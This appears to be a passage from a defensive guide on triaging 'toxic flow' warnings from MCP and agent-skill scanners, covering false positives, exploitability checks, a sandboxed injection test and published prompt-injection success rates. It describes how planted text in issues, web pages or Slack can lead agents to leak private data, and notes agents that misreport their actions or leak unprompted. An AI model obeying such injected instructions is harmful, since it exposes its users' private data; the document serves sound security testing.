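The count also assumes that one agent has all the tools. Suppose the developer uses two agents, one connected to filesystem and GitHub and the other to fetch and Slack. The first has 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 flows and the second has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. A scan that combined the two configurations would still report 504 flows, 346 of which need tools that no single agent has. AppSec Santa scanned each target separately in its 2026 audit, noting that a combined configuration would produce cross-server flows that no real user has.

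### Words matched without their meaning

Some scanners classify tools by searching their names and descriptions for particular words. In *I built a red-team scanner for MCP servers*, Munene describes false positives that one such scanner, ghostprobe, produced on the official example servers. It flagged the filesystem server's `read_text_file` as a tool that executes code, because the rule matched the word "system" and the description contains "file system". On the sequential-thinking server, it classified a "thought history" as private data because of the word "history". Munene changed the first rule to require an execution verb with an object, and dropped "history" as too weak a signal.

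A wrong label matters most when no other tool fills that role. In the four-server example, one more private-data label would add 56 flows to a finding the developer would have received anyway. In a setup with only fetch and sequential-thinking, fetch already fills the other two roles, so a scanner that combined servers and treated the word "history" as a sign of private data would report a finding solely because of that word.

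Cisco's scanner made similar mistakes in AppSec Santa's audit, which ran its text-matching rules on 33 servers. One rule matches phrases such as "you must call this function", which an attacker might put in a tool description to control the agent. It flagged context7, a popular server that supplies software documentation, because one tool's description tells the agent to call it before the tool that queries the documentation. All eight of the audit's "prompt injection" detections, on three servers, came from similar instructions about the order in which to call tools. Another rule treated "name" as a sign of personal data and flagged a tool that returns the name of a software project. A third flagged a tool because its description mentions `<script>` tags, although the description says the tool removes them.

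The suspicion behind the "must call" rule has some basis, because a poisoned description also works by giving the agent orders. Invariant Labs holds that tools should not give agents instructions at all, and its list of warnings includes one for words such as "crucial" and "important". By that standard, context7's wording is poor practice, even if it is harmless. A list of phrases can't distinguish a harmless order from a hostile one, so someone has to read what the agent is told to do.

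### Intended functions reported as threats

The server with the most detections in the audit was browser-devtools-mcp, which lets an agent control a web browser. Cisco's scanner raised nine detections across its 51 tools, eight of them for things the server exists to do, such as taking screenshots, opening pages and running JavaScript. (The ninth was the tool that removes script tags.)

Security tools trigger these warnings because their work involves secrets and public reports of flaws. Snyk's *source-code-scanning* (2026), an audit of an agent skill that searches code for leaked passwords and keys, rates the skill high-risk because it would put the secrets it finds into the model's context. It adds a medium-risk warning because the skill reads public repositories. Snyk's *code-security* (2026) gives another skill the same medium-risk warning for running `npm audit`, `trivy` and Snyk's own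 `snyk test`, which read public security advisories and package data.

These warnings can be valid even when every tool is working as intended and none is malicious because, as Snyk points out, a toxic flow can arise from tools that were each added for a legitimate reason. The skill that searches for leaked keys brings secrets and outsiders' text into the same context, and it needs only a sink to complete a toxic flow.

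The warning about `npm audit` is weaker, because an attacker would probably have to get hostile text into an advisory or into the data of a package that the project uses, which is much harder than opening an issue on GitHub. Both risks get the same "third-party content" label, which doesn't show this difference.

### The audit of 33 servers

AppSec Santa's audit gives the clearest count of these mistakes. In April 2026, Cisco's scanner found 433 tools on the 33 servers and raised 27 detections on 10 of those servers. The reviewer, Suphi Cankurt, read the description behind each detection and judged 6 to be genuine concerns.

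| Judgement | Detections | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions about tool order | 8 | context7 and two other servers |
| Intended functions | 10 | Screenshots, page navigation, running JavaScript |
| Other false positives | 3 | A project name taken for personal data; a code checker flagged for running code |
| Genuine concerns | 6 | A file search that could find stored credentials; a tool that creates and runs database functions |

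Six out of 27 is a precision of 22%, but this figure is uncertain. Cankurt was the only reviewer and did not test whether an agent could be made to misuse the tools. The page also lists the warning about `pg_manage_query`, a tool for the Postgres database, as a false positive in the breakdown by type but as a genuine concern in the final list. Counting it as false lowers the precision to 19%. Leaving out a single server, browser-devtools-mcp, has a larger effect, raising the precision to 33%.

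The 21 mistaken detections fell on at most 21 of more than 400 harmless tools, or about 5%. AppSec Santa's "false positive rate" of 78% is the share of detections that were mistaken, though readers could take it to mean that the scanner flags most harmless tools. Precision was low because so few of the tools were a genuine concern. Owners still see many warnings because each server brings many tools. Someone who picked four of these 33 servers at random would have nearly a four in five chance of getting at least one that the scanner flagged.

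The audit also ran the April version of MCP-scan, the forerunner of Snyk's current scanner. MCP-scan reported that tool definitions on all 33 servers had changed between two successive requests, so the warning couldn't help an owner choose between servers. All the changes looked harmless to Cankurt.

These results don't measure the precision of toxic-flow warnings, because the 27 detections were matches on single tools. Only one of the judgements depended on a combination of tools. Cankurt considered desktop-commander's credential search more serious because another tool on that server had been flagged for code execution, which might let an agent find secrets and then send them out. The sample is also limited because Cankurt included only servers that run without outside accounts or keys. This excludes services like Slack, where much of a developer's untrusted content and many of the sinks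 would be.

### Role labels that ignore scope

A role label describes what a tool can do in general, but the risk depends on what it can reach in a particular setup. GitHub's `get_file_contents` can read any repository the owner's access token covers. In the exploit Invariant Labs demonstrated, the token covered private repositories. If the token were limited to public repositories, the tool would have nothing private to read. A scanner that examines only the tool list, as ghostprobe does, would still label it a private-data tool.

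Sinks have the same problem. Posting to a Slack channel that only colleagues can read doesn't send data to an outsider, though it may show colleagues something they shouldn't see. If the channel is shared with a customer, the same tool can send data outside the company.

In the four-server example, the number of flows depends heavily on scope. If the GitHub token covers only public repositories, the private-data tools fall from nine to six and the flows from 504 to 336. If the Slack workspace is also closed to outsiders, its two untrusted-content tools and two sinks no longer count, which leaves 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 flows. The finding still applies, because the agent can read a web page, open a local file and put its contents into a web request.

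The best-documented case of a missing destination comes from agent skills. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills they maintain for research tasks such as analyzing gene data or querying scientific databases. They scan it with Cisco's skill scanner, which combines several kinds of rules with a language model, and publish the results. The report of 24 August 2026 contains 988 findings, 34 of them critical.

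Three rules produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. Each fires when a skill reads an environment variable (a setting in which programs often keep passwords and keys) and makes a network request. A skill normally does both when it uses a key, such as when it reads a database key and sends it to that database, but a skill that steals a key would do both too. Of the 11 skills with a critical finding, 8 openly name such a credential in their header. The rules do not detect whether the request goes to the service that issued the key.

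The library's maintainers classify this pattern as a systematic false positive in their published triage record. The record covers an earlier scan, from 27 July, with 154 skills and 817 findings, and they concluded that none of the 33 critical findings was valid. Kassis and colleagues do not extend that conclusion to the 34 critical findings in the August report, which had not been triaged. Their company maintains the library, so it was judging its own work. The record also includes one genuine problem, since fixed, found by a fourth rule that also has "exfiltration" in its name. A maintainer who had dismissed every warning of data theft as the same false positive would have missed it.

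The same confusion appeared in Zha and colleagues' comparison of scanners, where one of the two false positives from Cisco's MCP scanner was a warning about ordinary use of an API key.

### Rules with too few conditions

TF001 requires three roles, but some scanners use the name "toxic flow" for a combination of two. mcp-audit, an open-source scanner, labels each server with capabilities such as reading files or using the network, then checks for seven pairs:

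| Rule | Combination | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| TOXIC-001 | File reading and outbound network | High |
| TOXIC-002 | File reading and email | High |
| TOXIC-003 | Access to stored secrets and outbound network | Critical |
| TOXIC-004 | File reading and shell commands | High |
| TOXIC-005 | Database access and outbound network | High |
| TOXIC-006 | Shell commands and outbound network | Critical |
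| TOXIC-007 | Git repository access and outbound network | Medium |

None of the pairs requires an untrusted-content tool. A server that has both capabilities can also match a rule by itself, so a single server that reads files and makes web requests is enough for a high-severity warning. The four-server example would match TOXIC-001 through filesystem and fetch, and probably TOXIC-007 through GitHub and fetch. Cankurt, in *mcp-audit*, still counted seven pairs in July 2026. (The program can also suggest which servers to remove.)

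Other scanners define the danger similarly. munio's *Scan Layers* describes a toxic flow as data moving from a sensitive source to a sink that can send it out, and MCTS looks for chains such as "read → exfil" and "read → exec". Two owners can therefore both have a "toxic flow" report based on different evidence.

The shorter rule is defensible because many network tools bring in outsiders' text as well as sending data out, so the missing condition is often met anyway. A file-reading tool can also be a source of untrusted content if the developer has just downloaded someone else's project. A scanner that required a tool with an obvious "untrusted" label could miss both routes. But the shorter rule doesn't identify where the attacker's text would come in, so the owner has to work that out. An agent that reads only the owner's files and sends email only when the owner asks may have no such entry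 point.

In AppSec Santa's audit, mcp-audit reported three toxic flows, all on `server-everything`, a demonstration server built to expose every kind of capability. Cankurt treated them as an illustration of the check rather than a real finding.

Zha and colleagues measured the effect of removing some of a scanner's conditions, though they studied chains in source code, not TF001 flows. Switching off SCAN-MCP's filters, which check the code behind each proposed source and sink, raised its tool-chain reports from 20 to 96 and the confirmed ones from 19 to 27. Only about one in ten of the additional reports was confirmed. Whether the extra findings justify the extra reports depends on how long each report takes to check.

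### Rules that fire on coincidence

As an owner adds tools or skills, the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of tools or skills. A library of *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 163 skills that Kassis and colleagues maintain make 13,203 pairs. Even a rule that flags only a small share of them will produce a long list of warnings.

Of the 988 findings in the August report, 449 were about pairs or groups of skills. The rule that produced the most findings flags skills whose descriptions seem to complement each other, because one might pass data to the other. It flagged only 2.3% of possible pairs, but that still came to 301 pairs. Kassis and colleagues say that the cross-skill rules "fire on structural coincidence". One finding treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a single possible relay.

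They attribute the flags to function words, the small connecting words that appear in any description. They tested how closely the flagged skills were related by measuring the cosine similarity of their descriptions, which here runs from 0 for no shared vocabulary to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. Flagged pairs averaged 0.020 and the others 0.013, so the descriptions in both kinds of pair shared almost no vocabulary. None of the library's 20 most similar pairs was among the 301.

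This test shows that the rule's results barely depend on what the skills are about. It isn't conclusive, because two skills can form a dangerous combination without resembling each other. For example, a skill that reads patient records and one that posts to a website might share very few words. A rule for dangerous combinations would need to account for what each skill reads and where it can send data.

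The same report marks 147 of the 163 skills named in these findings as safe, and 703 of its findings have low severity. Counting findings makes the library look much worse than counting the skills that the scanner marked unsafe.

### The opposite error

Word lists also cause scanners to miss flows. When Munene first ran ghostprobe on GitHub's server, the scanner identified tools that could read private repositories and public issues, but it found no sink and therefore no toxic flow. Its rules matched tools that "send" data by email or a web request. GitHub's tools "create" issues, "post" comments and "push" files, and any of these can put private data where an outsider can read it. Invariant Labs had already demonstrated this flow in 2025.

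Munene fixed this by treating any write to a shared remote service as a possible way for data to leave, while still excluding writes to local files. ghostprobe then reported the flow as critical and named three tools for each role. One of the private-data tools was `push_files`, which writes to a repository and doesn't obviously read anything private, so this label looks like another mistake. The finding holds without it because `get_file_contents`, also on the list, reads private files.

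Missing labels can do more harm than extra ones because the number of flows is the product of the number of tools in each role, so overlooking every tool in one role reduces it to zero. If GitHub were the only server and a scanner overlooked its five sinks, the count would fall from 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 to zero, and the developer would get no warning. In the four-server example, the same mistake would leave 7 × 9 × 3 = 189 flows through fetch and Slack, so the developer would still get one.

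## How to test whether one flagged flow can be exploited

A TF001 finding predicts that data will leave if several conditions all hold, so an owner can close it by showing that one of them fails. It makes sense to start with the conditions that take only minutes to check. Testing whether the model would obey an attacker's text comes last, because it takes the most work and the result is a probability.

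### Six checks that need no attack

The owner first needs a full list of the tools that could take part in the flow, since a scan report may name only a few. The owner can stop investigating only if a check rules out every tool that could fill one of the flow's roles. A TF002 finding doesn't require private data or a way to send data out, so the owner can skip the questions about credentials and sinks and ask what the destructive tool could damage.

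1. Are the tools' roles right? Read each tool's documentation, or its code if that is available, and call it once with harmless input to see what comes back and where anything goes. The inquiry ends if no tool the agent has can fill one of the roles. It continues if the scanner mislabelled one tool but another, such as a terminal, can do the same job.
2. Can an outsider write what the source returns? From an account with no special rights, submit a harmless but recognizable sentence, then call the source tool by hand and see whether the sentence comes back. Text can also arrive indirectly, as the support email did in the attack on Cursor through Jira. The inquiry ends if the only people whose text can get there are ones the owner would trust to instruct the agent.
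3. Are all the tools available in the same session? Separate agents don't pool their tools. List the tools from inside a running session, because the configuration file may omit built-in ones. Then look for anything the sessions share. Wu and colleagues treat two tools as connected if one saves content in a file, database, search index or cache and the other later reads it. Two agents that use the same notes folder can pass an attacker's text along in this way. The inquiry ends if no session has all the roles and the sessions share nothing.
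4. What can this credential read? Use the agent's own credential, not the owner's account, and list everything it reaches. Include files on the machine, stored keys and anything the user habitually pastes into the conversation. The inquiry ends if none of it is confidential.
5. Can the sink reach someone outside? Have the tool write a harmless marker, then try to read the marker from an account outside the organisation. For a tool that makes web requests, request an address on a server the tester owns and look in that server's log. A list of approved sites settles the matter only if outsiders can't collect data from those sites, and an attacker can often open an account on an approved file-sharing or code-hosting service. The inquiry ends if no sink gets anything to an outsider.
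6. Does a step need a person's approval, and would that person see the data leaving? Trigger the step with dummy data and look at the dialog. It may cut off a long message, or show the file but not the recipient. There may also be no person involved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the default permission mode in Claude Code is now "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The inquiry can end here if the setup enforces approval on every route and the dialog shows both the data and the destination. Even then the owner is relying on someone to read it, and people often approve such requests without much thought.

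### A safe end-to-end test

A finding that survives these checks has a working route in this setup, as far as anyone can tell without trying it. The remaining question is whether a stranger's text could make the agent take that route. Testing this safely needs some preparation:

- An isolated copy of the setup, ideally on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that the tester can reset after each run. Zha and colleagues rebuilt servers on virtual machines from their documentation and declared dependencies. The copy should have the same model, versions, settings and permissions as the original, but its own accounts and credentials, so that a successful attack can't touch anything real.
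- Dummy data containing a unique string, stored where the private data would be. If the string turns up anywhere else, something has leaked. The data should otherwise look realistic, because Anthropic found signs inside its models that they can recognize a test without mentioning it.
- A destination the tester owns, such as a web server or a second test account. The copy's network should block everything else that the setup doesn't need in order to run.
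- A written statement of what will count as success, made before the first run. The evidence should come from the destination's log, since an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

The tester then makes four runs, resetting the copy before each:

1. Call the tools by hand in the predicted order and see whether the string reaches the destination. If it can't get there when someone is trying to send it, there is no need to involve a model.
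2. Call the last tool alone, giving it only what an outsider could supply without the earlier steps. This is the control that Zha and colleagues ran on their 19 confirmed chains. If the string still arrives, the last tool is dangerous by itself, and removing the untrusted source won't fix it.
3. Place a test instruction in the source, using only the access an outsider would have, and ask the agent to do an ordinary job that involves reading it. The instruction should ask only for the dummy string to go to the tester's destination.
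4. Give the agent the same job with the instruction removed. In the AgentRaft study, agents often sent out private data that no attacker had asked for. If the string arrives in this run too, the agent is leaking without any injection.

Because a model may behave differently each time, the tester should repeat the third and fourth runs and log every tool call. A run can fail for reasons unrelated to security. In Wu and colleagues' tests, these included missing files or credentials, values in the wrong format, permission requests, and agents that chose a different tool or skipped a step.

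The log helps the tester tell these cases apart:

| What the log shows | What the run was evidence of |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the planted text | Nothing, because the attack did not take place |
| The agent read it and carried on with the job | The model resisted this text on this occasion |
| The agent tried to obey, and a missing file or login stopped it | Nothing, until the tester repairs the copy |
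| The agent tried to obey, and a security setting stopped it | The setting blocked this route |
| The string reached the destination | The finding is confirmed |

The tester should supply missing files and repair broken logins. Wu and colleagues rewrote the user's request to ask for the whole chain, but the tester should not do this, because the test would then provide little evidence about injection.

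Most of the work is in building the copy. Once Wu and colleagues had their 20 applications running, their program took an average of less than two minutes and about 51,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per candidate chain. An owner who has built a copy may as well test every finding that survived the checks.

### The browser that uploaded a local file

The browser-control server that Zha and colleagues examined shows how the checks work in practice. Its `browser_navigate` tool opens a page, `browser_click` clicks an element on it, and `browser_file_upload` uploads a file from the user's machine to the page.

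The tools do fill the roles, though a quick reading could miss this. Opening a page brings in untrusted content. Uploading reads private data and sends it out, so one tool fills two roles, though its description suggests only ordinary file selection. Clicking seems to have no role, but the attack needs it to activate the page's file-selection control.

The next two checks don't rule out an attack either. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can write what the source returns unless the owner has restricted the browser to trusted sites. All three tools come from one server, so an agent connected to it normally has all of them.

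No login protects the files. The upload tool accepted a sensitive path such as `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. If the tool had accepted only files from a dedicated upload folder, and the owner kept nothing confidential there, the tester could have stopped at this check. The sink reaches an outsider because the attacker owns the page.

Approval helps less than it might appear to, because the upload call contains the file's path but the two earlier calls determined who would receive it. If the dialog showed only the upload call, the person would see which file was being sent but not where. They would probably reject an upload of `/etc/passwd`, but might well approve a file called `report.pdf`.

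The sandbox test showed that these tools can leak a file, but it didn't measure how often a model would make the three calls in response to instructions on a web page.

About two weeks after the vendor called the report out of scope, an update to how the upload tool handles file paths fixed the problem. The vendor's first answer was about responsibility and didn't affect any of the checks, so an owner who dismissed the finding because of it would have dismissed a working leak. The owner should repeat the hand-made calls on the updated version. If the tool now refuses the path, the owner can close the finding for that file, but any confidential file the tool will still upload can reach the attacker's page.

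### How often current models obey injected instructions

Published rates for current models run from about one attempt in a thousand to more than half, depending mainly on who is attacking. The fullest figures are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November.)

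The low figures come from a fixed set of attacks. The security company Gray Swan collected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in its public competitions and ran them in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with up to 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the model controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. An owner's risk therefore depends on the model as well as the agent program.

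The higher figures come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it by having it practice on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model. It later trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. In the table, "safeguards" means an extra layer that inspects tool results for injected instructions, except in the browser test, where it means auto mode, which adds the classifier for dangerous calls. The browser test used attacks developed against an older Claude model, with 10 attempts at each scenario.

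| Test of Fable 5.1 | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, first Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

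Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. Even so, a single success rate is weak evidence of how well a model resists attack, because the rate can depend heavily on the attacker. On the same 40 coding scenarios with safeguards off, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of attempts with the first version of Shade and 90.93% with the stronger version.

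OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, from August 2026, lie between these extremes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect injection across the model's three versions. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Toxic flows depend on indirect injection, so an owner who sees a very low figure should check which type of attack was tested.

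The system card also shows why anyone running a test at home should log which model answered each request. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a classifier detects certain sensitive subjects. In the first Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore mostly measures the older model. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the model's extended reasoning because a default setting had changed, so a tester should set such options explicitly and write them down.

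### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is still nearly 10%. An attacker could make a hundred attempts fairly quickly against an agent that reads every new issue in a busy public repository.

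Independence is a strong assumption, though, and results for several Claude models are lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one older model, and VentureBeat gives them for another, Opus 4.6, when it controls a computer through its screen. The other three rows come from the September system card.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | What the formula predicts |
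|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The last row is approximate because rounding matters a good deal at 0.1%. For Opus 4.6, about eight independent attempts would have done as well as the 200 actual attempts.

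The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose an attack always works on 1 setup in 100 and never works on the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, and a hundred attempts on every setup will break only 1% of them, not the 63% the formula predicts. The Shade results show a milder version of this. If 9.26% of attempts had succeeded on every coding scenario, 200 attempts on each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine remained unbroken. When the success rate differs between setups but stays constant within each, applying the formula to the average rate either overestimates the share of setups broken or gets it right.

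It can also give too low an answer if the attacker learns from failures, because the success rate then rises from one attempt to the next. The rate measured on first attempts is then a poor guide to the rate on the fiftieth. The jump for Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% shows how much an attacker can improve, although Shade learned during training, not during the test.

An attacker doesn't need many attempts on one target. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works on 0.1% of the agents that read it, the attacker can expect one success from that mailing. Each owner's risk from the email is small, unless the attack always works on their setup.

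### When a failed test closes a finding

A failed test justifies closing a finding if the tester can name what stopped the attack and has shown that it blocks every route. For example, a token that covers only public repositories is enough if no other tool can read anything private. An upload tool that refuses every path outside a folder with nothing confidential in it is also enough. The owner should record the reason for closing the finding and the versions and settings it depends on, and reopen the finding when any of those change.

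If the test failed because the copy lacked a login or a storage service, the finding stays open.

When only the model's refusal stopped the attack, the number of runs matters. If the model refused in all *n* independent runs, the highest success rate reasonably compatible with that result (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval) is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs, all resisted | Success rate could still be as high as | Chance of a leak in 100 independent attempts at that rate |
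|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Few owners will run a test 300 times, and even 3,000 runs would cover only attacks like the ones tested. Wu and colleagues found that most of the attacks a model blocked in plain form succeeded once they were disguised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

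Results of this kind also go out of date. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and began counting requests that an older model answered.

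If the model resists the attack, that is therefore a reason to lower the finding's priority, or to accept the risk and record that decision, but not to mark the finding as a false positive. An owner who relies on the model's resistance will have to repeat the test whenever the model changes, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

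## How to rank and filter the findings

Few owners can fully test every flow in a long report, so they have to decide which findings to work on first and which, if any, to leave unread.

### Severity labels

Many scanners attach a severity to each finding. For example, mcp-audit gives each of its seven toxic pairs a fixed severity based only on the two capabilities involved. A pair therefore gets the same severity in an agent that reads strangers' bug reports as in one that reads only its owner's notes. The severity roughly measures how much damage the flow could do, but not how likely that damage is.

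This can put findings in the wrong order. TOXIC-007, which pairs Git repository access with outbound network access, is the rule that best fits the GitHub exploit of May 2025, but it is the only pair graded medium. mcp-audit also comes as a GitHub Action, which can scan a project whenever its code changes. By default, the Action fails the build only for findings graded high or above, so a flow that researchers have publicly demonstrated would not stop the build if TOXIC-007 were the only match.

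A harmless skill can also get a very high score. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. The registry judged two of the paper's examples clean, but both scored 100 on the risk scale of SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, while clean skills averaged 22. One of the two copies the user's meeting notes into local files, and the other handles biometric data. Koc and colleagues consider both the clean verdict and the high score correct, because the score describes what the user puts at stake and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

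Labels don't help a reviewer rank findings when nearly every finding has the same one. *After the Party*, a later study of ClawHub, counted the raw labels from the registry's language-model scanner and found 22,862 skills marked "suspicious" and one marked "malicious".

### Likelihood, harm and cost

A severity label can still serve as a first guess at harm. To get a useful order, the owner needs two more estimates:

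priority = likelihood × harm / cost of the fix

Likelihood is the chance that an attack through the flow succeeds within a year. It depends on who can write to the source, how often the agent reads it, and how often the model follows planted instructions. Harm is the loss if the attack succeeds, and the cost of the fix includes any work it slows down. The table applies the formula, with invented numbers, to three flows from the four-server setup (filesystem, fetch, GitHub and Slack).

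| Flow | Likelihood | Harm | Expected loss | Fix and its cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's GitHub issue → private repositories → public pull request | 4% | $50,000 | $2,000 | Turn on Lockdown mode, $50 | 40 |
| Web page → local files → web request | 3% | $100,000 | $3,000 | Limit fetch to listed sites, $600 | 5 |
| Customer's Slack message → internal messages → channel shared with the customer | 0.5% | $20,000 | $100 | Move the customer to a separate workspace, $200 | 0.5 |

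The web flow has the largest expected loss, and mcp-audit's grades would also put it above the GitHub flow. The GitHub flow still comes first because its fix takes a few minutes. The Slack flow's priority is below 1, which means its fix costs more than a year's expected loss. Its owner might reasonably accept the risk and record that decision, although a fix that lasts several years could still pay for itself.

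Nobody knows these likelihoods precisely, so it helps to check how large an error would change the order. The GitHub flow stays ahead of the web flow unless the owner has overestimated its likelihood, relative to the web flow's, by more than a factor of eight. That margin is comfortable for the first two places, but the margin would be too small if the priorities were 40 and 30.

The formula favours easy fixes, so a serious flow that is hard to fix can stay near the bottom of the list for years. If the owner could not recover from a leak, such as one that exposes patients' records, the owner should deal with that flow first, whatever its ratio.

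### Ranking fixes instead of flows

The table treats each flow as if it had its own fix, but Lockdown mode does much more than close one flow. If it covers all four of GitHub's untrusted-content tools, it closes 288 of the setup's 504 flows. A list ranked by flow would recommend the same change 288 times. A list of fixes is much shorter:

| Fix | What no longer counts | Flows closed | Flows left |
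|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on GitHub's Lockdown mode | 4 untrusted-content tools | 288 | 216 |
| Close Slack to outsiders | 2 untrusted-content tools, 2 sinks | 234 | 270 |
| Limit the GitHub token to public repositories | 3 private-data tools | 168 | 336 |
| Limit fetch to sites that outsiders can neither write to nor collect data from | 1 untrusted-content tool, 1 sink | 126 | 378 |

The effects of these changes can't be added together. Lockdown mode and the Slack change seem to close 288 + 234 = 522 flows, more than exist, because the sum double-counts the many flows that either change would close on its own. With both in place, 1 × 9 × 6 = 54 flows remain.

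The number of flows is a poor measure of risk. The 54 remaining flows all begin with a web page, and together they can still leak everything the agent can read. Closing the other 450 removed 89% of the original 504 flows, but an attacker who can publish a web page has lost only some of the ways to send the data out.

It is better to rank fixes by how much each would reduce the total expected loss, given the fixes already in place. The owner can divide that reduction by the cost of the fix, make the fix with the highest ratio, and then recalculate for the rest. Scoring 504 flows one by one would be tedious, but the owner can usually score the tools and combine the scores, because the likelihood of an attack depends mostly on the untrusted-content tool and the harm depends mostly on the private data.

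### Hitting sets

An owner who wants to close every flow can look for the smallest set of parts whose removal would do it. A set that includes at least one part of every flow is called a hitting set. mcp-audit searches for one among the servers and recommends it. In an example from its documentation, removing `fetch` alone breaks three attack paths.

Finding the smallest hitting set can take very long when there are many parts, so mcp-audit uses a greedy method. A greedy search removes whichever server lies on the most unbroken paths, counts again, and repeats until no path is left. Applied to the 504 flows of the four-server setup, it would go like this:

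| Servers removed | Flows left |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| GitHub | 54 |
| GitHub and Slack | 4 |
| GitHub, Slack and fetch | 0 |

The greedy answer is the smallest possible in this case, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose server A shares a path with each of B, C and D, and each of those three also shares a path with a partner of its own, for six paths in all. The greedy search removes A first, because A lies on three paths and no other server lies on more than two. It then has to remove one server from each of the three remaining pairs, for a total of four. Removing only B, C and D would have broken all six paths. The recommendation is therefore a good suggestion, but not always the minimum set, as the documentation calls it.

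For TF001 flows there is a simple rule that makes the search unnecessary. If every untrusted-content tool can combine with every private-data tool and every sink, any hitting set must contain all the tools in at least one role. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose a set leaves at least one tool in each role: an untrusted-content tool *u*, a private-data tool *p* and a sink *s*.
2. Then *u*, *p* and *s* form a flow that contains nothing from the set, so the set doesn't break every flow.

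The smallest hitting set is therefore the smallest role, which in the example setup is the 7 untrusted-content tools. Removing whole servers is worse because each role is spread over three servers. The owner would have to remove three of the four servers, and the agent could do very little with only filesystem or only fetch left.

Narrowing a role is usually less disruptive than removing it. In the table of fixes, Lockdown mode, the Slack change and the limit on fetch together leave no tool that can bring in an outsider's text. This closes all 504 flows and keeps all four servers. However, the agent can no longer read strangers' bug reports or browse freely, and the owner has to confirm that the three settings cover every route.

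Removing a server makes sense when nobody uses it or when it is the only one that fills some role, which is probably why removing `fetch` was so effective in mcp-audit's example. If some tools can't pass data to each other, fewer removals may be enough, but the owner first has to show which combinations are impossible.

### The price of SCAN-MCP's filters

Ranking leaves every finding on the list, whereas a filter removes some before anyone reads them. The test in which Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters shows what that costs. (The filters work partly by matching keywords for known operations, such as running a command.)

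| | Reports | Confirmed | Reports read per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, with filters | 150 | 124 | 1.2 |
| All findings, without filters | 519 | 168 | 3.1 |
| Tool chains, with filters | 20 | 19 | 1.1 |
| Tool chains, without filters | 96 | 27 | 3.6 |

The filters removed 369 reports. Analysts could not confirm 325 of them, but the other 44 were real, which is 26% of all the reports confirmed without filters. For tool chains, the filters removed 30% of the confirmed reports. These figures include only the problems lost to filtering, and SCAN-MCP may have missed others in both runs.

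The average of 3.1 reports per confirmed finding understates the extra work of going without filters. With filters, 150 reports yield 124 confirmed findings. Removing the filters adds 369 reports but only 44 findings, or 8.4 reports per additional finding. If each report takes half an hour to check, the extra reports take about 185 hours, a little over four hours per additional finding. That might be worthwhile for a company that stores customers' payment data, but probably not for someone with a hobby project.

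The 44 lost findings also probably differ from the 124 that got through, because a filter that recognizes known operations by keyword will more often drop attacks that use unusual code.

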